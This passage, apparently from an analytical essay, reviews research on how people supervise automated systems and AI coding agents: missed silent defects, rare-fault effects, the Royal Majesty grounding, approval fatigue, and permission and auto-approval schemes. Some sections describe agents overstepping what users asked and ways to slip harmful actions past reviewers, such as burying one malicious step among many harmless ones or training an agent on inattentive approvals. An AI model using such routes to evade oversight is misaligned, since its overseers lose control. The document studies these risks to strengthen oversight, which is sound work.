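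Anthropic has an interest in these results because they support a product change it announced in the same post. That doesn't make the figure wrong, and the large sample and blind design are strengths. But 13.6% is best read as the hit rate of paid testers in one artificial setting. An independent team could learn more by giving each developer a familiar project with several planted faults and some harmless oddities. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

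### Hidden defects in code that passes its checks

The testers had to notice a dangerous command on the screen, but someone who reviews an agent's finished code may face a defect with no warning. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues studied both silent and visible defects. Each of their 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent.

In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a visible defect, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which the checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

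In one task, for example, the agent wrote code that was meant to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds. The silent defect was that it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants readily noticed the visible defects but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each participant got:

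| What happened with the silent defect | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant check | 26 |
| Fixed it in another way | 2 |

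Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, so a record of whether they had checked would have made nearly all of them look diligent. Most failures happened because the checks couldn't have revealed the defect. A planted-fault test should therefore score whether the supervisor's checks could have revealed the fault, as well as the final decision.

Detection also depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund problem, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged classes when one began just as another ended. Someone with a 75% chance of catching each fault would pass a test that requires catching at least three of five about 90% of the time, while someone with an 8% chance would pass less than 1% of the time. An organization should therefore try planted faults on people whose competence it already knows before using them to judge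 anyone.

Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but their checks were more often relevant, and they recognized more of the defects that the checks revealed. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions," so the improvement may come partly from knowing about the test and might not last in ordinary work.

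A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

People who missed a defect usually didn't know it. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Seeing their first results didn't make their confidence noticeably more accurate. Similarly, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that a new display of an agent's requirements and assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

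Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, at least for comparing one person's tasks. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the five-point scale in the task where they caught the defect. The ratings were less useful for comparing people, since someone who generally gave high ratings didn't necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones.

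Participants also spent longer on tasks in which they fixed the silent defect, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't. They went without typing for 62% of the time when they fixed the defect and 43% when they didn't, and may have been reading or thinking during these pauses. But some of the extra time probably went into repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that a longer review would have caught it in the other tasks.

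Eye movements didn't reliably distinguish successful tasks from unsuccessful ones. Participants made fewer fixations a minute in successful tasks overall, but the 16 who caught one defect and missed the other made more in their successful tasks. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't distinguish successful tasks from unsuccessful ones either.

Dhanorkar and colleagues criticize oversight research for relying on artificial checking tasks, and this study has the same limitation. Its programs were short, the researchers chose the defects, and participants had no stake in the code. One participant said they would have checked more if the task had mattered.

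Knowledge of programming was associated with better detection, while experience with AI agents was not. Participants rated their own skill in Python:

| Python proficiency | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 17% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57% |

This makes sense, because a person has to know how a program can go wrong to think of a test that would reveal the fault, and frequent use of agents doesn't necessarily teach that. So an organization shouldn't assume that the people who use AI agents most are its best supervisors.

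The groups are too small for the exact percentages to be reliable. If the six beginners had fixed one more defect between them, their rate would have risen from 17% to 25%. The study could also have missed a modest benefit of experience with agents.

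## Where skilled supervision still fails, and what reduces the failures

A supervisor who knows her system well and watches sensible cues will still miss some faults. She misses them for different reasons, which have different remedies, and some remedies have much better evidence than others.

### Faults that hardly ever occur

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they examine every item. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in 100 did. They also stopped searching sooner when tools were rare. The effect differs from complacency because the volunteers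 had no automation to rely on and no other task to attend to.

A 2007 follow-up by Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity mainly changes the response criterion and leaves sensitivity about the same. Such a shift can even be sensible. If p is the share of items that contain a target, the criterion that produces the fewest errors of both kinds is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

When half of the items contain a target, the best criterion for someone with a d′ of 3 is 0, and she misses about 7% of targets. When only 1% of items contain one, the best criterion is about 1.5, and she misses about half of the targets. Missing that many is a mistake only if a miss is worse than a false alarm, as it usually is when the target is a bomb or a command that deletes a database.

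Several attempts to make people adopt a better criterion failed in the 2007 experiments. Interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and feedback was immediate did work. People then kept a better criterion when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) tried the simpler remedy of letting people correct their previous answer. This removed most of the effect, which suggests that many misses were hasty key presses that people regretted at once. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later found that people still missed many rare targets in harder searches. A chance to undo an approval is therefore worth having, but it won't help someone who never noticed the fault.

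Bursts of planted faults could help people who supervise AI agents in the same way, but these experiments used still pictures and don't show that this would work. Good cues should also help. In the earlier example of 20,000 steps, a supervisor who opens only the steps with the cue finds a fault in about one in six, rather than one in 200, so she has much more reason to keep looking carefully.

### Several signals with one weak point

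On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, describes officers who checked the ship's position every hour, in good weather, and never noticed the error.

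The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston, and its autopilot took the ship's position from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The estimate didn't allow for wind and current, which pushed the ship off its route by an average of half a mile an hour for the next day and a half.

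The officers were watching several signals, all of which looked normal.

| Signal | What it seemed to show | Why it couldn't reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's position alarm | Silence meant that the GPS agreed with the autopilot's own estimate to within 200 meters | Both estimates now used the same compass and speed readings |
| Hourly positions on the paper chart | The ship was on its route | The officers copied the positions from the GPS |
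| Map on the radar screen | The ship was on its route | The map used the GPS position |
| Radar echo where the officers expected the first buoy | The ship had reached the traffic lane to Boston | The echo probably came from a different buoy, about 15 miles away |

The officers had some reason to trust the alarm. When the GPS had given unreliable positions on earlier voyages, the alarm had usually sounded and the map had jumped about. They had learned to rely on these signs, which worked for brief disturbances, but they had not learned that the signs would fail if the receiver switched to dead reckoning permanently.

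Agreement between signals is reassuring only if a fault would make them disagree. Suppose three independent signs of being on course are each one-fifth as likely when the navigation has failed as when it is working. Seeing all three divides the odds of a failure by 125. But the alarm, the chart and the map were all just as likely to look normal after the cable came loose as before, so even together they had a likelihood ratio of about 1 for this fault. They could still have revealed other problems, such as an autopilot that wasn't following the route.

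The ship had an independent check in the chart room, a Loran-C receiver that worked out its position from radio stations on land. The NTSB reported that the receiver showed the correct position after the grounding and found no evidence that it had malfunctioned during the voyage. The navigator expected the two systems to agree to within a mile in the open sea and about 500 meters near the US coast. At half a mile an hour, the ship would have drifted beyond those limits within hours, so even one careful comparison in each four-hour watch should have revealed the problem on the first day. The chief officer testified that he compared the systems at 5 and 6 p.m. on the day of the accident and found them about a mile apart. By then the ship was probably more than 10 miles off course, and the NTSB concluded that the officers weren't deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

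The depth alarm didn't depend on the GPS either. The officers normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 meters of water under the ship, but they had left it at zero, the setting for harbors. Set to 3 meters, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

Independent evidence did reach the bridge that evening. Lookouts reported high red lights that ships in the traffic lane can't normally see, and later blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He hadn't found the next buoy, but he told the captain he had, because the GPS showed the ship on its route. He could have steered by hand at any time but did so only when the ship suddenly swerved, a few minutes before it ran aground.

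The NTSB recommended that such systems compare several independent position receivers and warn the crew when they disagree. It also recommended that important alarms continue until someone silences them. The GPS receiver's warning had been one second of chirping in the chart room, followed by small letters on its screen. These recommendations are based on an analysis of the accident rather than a trial, and the NTSB says only that comparing receivers might have prevented it. But by the end the discrepancy was so large that an automatic comparison would almost certainly have detected it.

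Someone supervising a coding agent can face the same problem if the agent writes both the program and its tests. If the agent has misunderstood the task, the tests may pass because they contain the same misunderstanding. A test someone else writes from the original requirements is a more independent check, much as Loran-C was for the GPS.

### Losing the skill to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away the practice people need to intervene. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including failures of the automation. But people keep a skill by using it and seeing the results. An operator who has only watched for months may have become clumsy at controlling the plant by hand and slow to recall knowledge she once used every day.

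She also has to take over when something unusual has happened, so the task needs more skill than usual, and she may not know the plant's current state because she hasn't been controlling it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs an operator's help, may require the greatest investment in operator training. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, and that later operators would have no chance to learn those skills.

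Some experimental evidence supports this. In the life-support simulation described earlier, Manzey and colleagues found that students had problems returning to manual work only if they had used the most highly automated aid, which could also carry out repairs. The argument applies less clearly to people who direct AI agents. A developer who corrects an agent many times a day practices judging code and explaining what is wrong with it. She may still lose the ability to write or repair the code herself, which she will need if the agent can't fix its own mistake.

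Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that wasn't practical. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested brief returns to manual control in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. They used the same kind of flight simulation as in the complacency experiments, with three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine gauges from the automation for 10 minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did. The gauges stayed automated throughout for the comparison groups.

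All of the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Two groups then had 10 minutes of manual control, and both detected significantly more failures after the automation resumed than they had before. An organization might therefore be able to reserve manual periods for people whose monitoring has declined, if it can measure that.

This is good evidence that a return to manual control can restore attention, at least for the rest of a session. It is weaker evidence about Bainbridge's main concern, because the gauges were easy to read and the response was simple. Keeping up the skill to land an aircraft or repair a complicated program presumably takes much more practice than ten minutes of watching gauges.

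### Faults a supervisor has never experienced

A supervisor may know that a system can fail and still not look for a kind of failure she has never seen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing failures during training helps more than a warning. They analyzed results from 23 engineering students who supervised a version of the same life-support simulation with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults.

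The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers made sure the students found out. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth and last.

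| | Only warned | Also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

Experience of missed alarms made a large difference to how students handled the first silent fault but almost none to how they handled the second, probably because by then the other students had experienced a missed alarm too. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 80% and 18% is unlikely to be due to chance.

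The training did not improve how students checked the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings, and 74% of all students accepted the wrong diagnosis, with little difference between the groups. Students who rejected it had checked more thoroughly from the beginning, opening 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it.

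Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same laboratory that produced the reverse pattern. Students who had received wrong diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they didn't look at the system more often when the aid gave no alarm. In the terms used earlier, missed alarms reduced reliance, and wrong diagnoses reduced compliance. Training therefore has to include each important kind of failure. For example, someone who has seen an AI agent crash repeatedly may still believe it when it reports that everything went well.

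These results qualify the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training can't prevent automation bias. Some training clearly reduced some errors, but the students took the test the same day, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last through months without a failure.

Bainbridge also pointed out that nobody can rehearse every fault, and concluded that training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. For a navigator, one such strategy is to compare two sources that don't share any equipment. This would have worked on the Royal Majesty even if the officer didn't know that an antenna cable could come loose.

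### When there are too many requests to read

Designers can also reduce the number of decisions that a supervisor has to make. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats her attention as a limited budget that each request for approval uses up. In this model, a reviewer judges the first C requests perfectly and then becomes less reliable with each further one:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (number of requests so far − C)

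The reviewer's chance of judging a request correctly never falls below 20%. With a C of 25, that chance would be 80% at the 35th request and 20% from the 65th onward.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that an AI agent might take, 83 of which needed a person's approval or should never run. An AI model rated each action's risk, and the simulation sent actions above a chosen rating to the reviewer.

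| Requests before attention declines (C) | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking the reviewer about every action was never the safest policy. An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a C of 25 and a policy that sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the policy sent only 26%, the attack needed about 100 harmless actions before it began to work.

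No human reviewers took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed decline in attention. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, but that doesn't show how quickly one person's attention declines or how well a break restores it. The model is mainly useful for identifying what researchers need to measure.

#### Agents that learn when to ask

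An agent could also learn which actions a particular supervisor wants to see. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers. Eleven wanted an agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something was risky or unexpected. The researchers then built a coding agent that uses 13 features of an action to estimate whether it should ask the developer first. These include the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. The agent can go ahead silently, go ahead and mention the action in a summary, or stop and ask. Firm rules, such as never editing certain files, apply regardless of what it has learned.

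The test covered only 11 file changes and used invented developer histories instead of real developers. With a cautious developer's history, Hedwig asked in six cases, including all four in which another AI model rated a question necessary. Claude Code, given the same preferences in written instructions, asked in only two of those four. With a permissive history, Hedwig still asked four times, although the AI judge rated none of the questions necessary.

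A more serious problem is that Hedwig learns from approvals, which may not reflect any judgment. In the test, it inferred from a history with at least 90% approvals that the developer wanted fewer check-ins. The average Claude Code user approves 97% of prompts and would pass that threshold. An inattentive approver could therefore cause the agent to stop asking for approval. Designers could reduce this risk by having the agent learn only from approvals that followed some sign of examination, or by testing whether the developer catches planted faults before they let the agent ask less often.

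#### Rules that users write themselves

People can also decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared this with two alternatives in a study of 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested.

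One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI check let eight actions through and left the other ten, including all seven that went too far, for the group to approve or refuse. The third group set a rule of "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | AI check | Own rules |
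|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an excessive action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who set their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from the group asked to approve each action remained significant, but the difference from the AI check did not. The main reason they blocked so few was that they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when asked.

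Why they approved so many is unclear. People who disliked an action could have blocked it with a "never" rule, so the prompts may have gone mostly to people who were inclined to accept it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all excessive actions in this group went ahead, even counting the automatic decisions. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the study can't test this. They felt about as much in control as the other groups.

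Some approvals were probably reasonable. When 31 people in this group were asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm a flight, all of them agreed, and many users would welcome such a call even though they hadn't requested it. Other approvals are harder to defend. In 56 cases, someone had said before the task that the assistant should never take a certain action, and in 24 of those cases the same person later approved it.

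The study shows that fewer prompts don't automatically lead to more careful decisions. It doesn't refute the idea of an attention budget, since 18 prompts in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone. "Never" rules, which are set in advance, blocked 31 excessive actions without relying on anyone's attention later, but they also blocked 11 actions that the task required. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one person and asking about new recipients.

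#### An automated check before each action

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most routine approval prompts with an AI check. If the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. Anthropic says the program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session if the agent can't make progress. That return is a useful cue for the supervisor, because repeated blocks are more likely when an agent is pursuing something it shouldn't. At Gusto, a company that adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one block.

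Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but the overall rate of harm also depends on what share of each kind of session the systems flagged. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, for example, harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 0.072% compared with 0.063%. Users also chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

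The check misses some dangerous actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped Anthropic reduce the share of artificial attacks that got through in a test from 12% to 7%. These attacks were harder to detect than most ordinary mistakes, so the 7% isn't an estimate for everyday use. A second AI model may also misjudge a command for the same reason as the agent that proposed it, just as the autopilot and GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty made the same error. Anthropic could show how often this happens by reporting how well the check catches the agent's own mistakes, separately from designed attacks.

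### Should a person have to approve every step?

The strongest reason to require approval of every step is that some harm happens too quickly for anyone to interrupt. Approval beforehand doesn't depend on someone noticing a warning in time, and it makes clear who accepted each action. It also blocked the largest share of excessive actions in Yan's study, though there were only 18 of them.

The argument against requiring approval for every step is that people stop reading the requests when there are hundreds. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps in a day, 20 of which can't be undone, and the reviewer's attention begins to decline after 25 requests. In Turan's model, if she has to approve every step and the 20 are spread evenly through the day, she will judge only about 24% of the 20 correctly. If the agent asks only about those 20, she will judge them all correctly.

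This advantage depends on the software recognizing the 20 steps. If it finds only half of them, she will judge those 10 correctly and never see the rest, but 50% is still better than 24%. If it finds less than 24% of them, she would do better to review everything. The true figures are unknown, and real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. Still, the example shows why the main disagreement is about whether software can recognize dangerous steps more reliably than a tired person can.

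The alternative is to require only that the supervisor can intervene effectively. Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) takes roughly this approach for AI systems that the law classifies as high-risk, which include some used in hiring and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures suited to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but a person doesn't have to approve every step.

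As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, detect anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system safely. The law is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing and border control.

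A stop button alone wouldn't meet this standard. The officers of the Royal Majesty could override the autopilot at any time, but they couldn't tell from the signals they relied on that they needed to. To intervene effectively, a supervisor therefore needs an independent sign of trouble, enough time to respond, and knowledge of what to do.

The best policy for most work is probably to require approval for the few steps that can't be undone and to monitor the rest. Organizations should test both the approvals and the monitoring with planted faults, because requiring a supervisor to approve each request doesn't ensure that she reads it.
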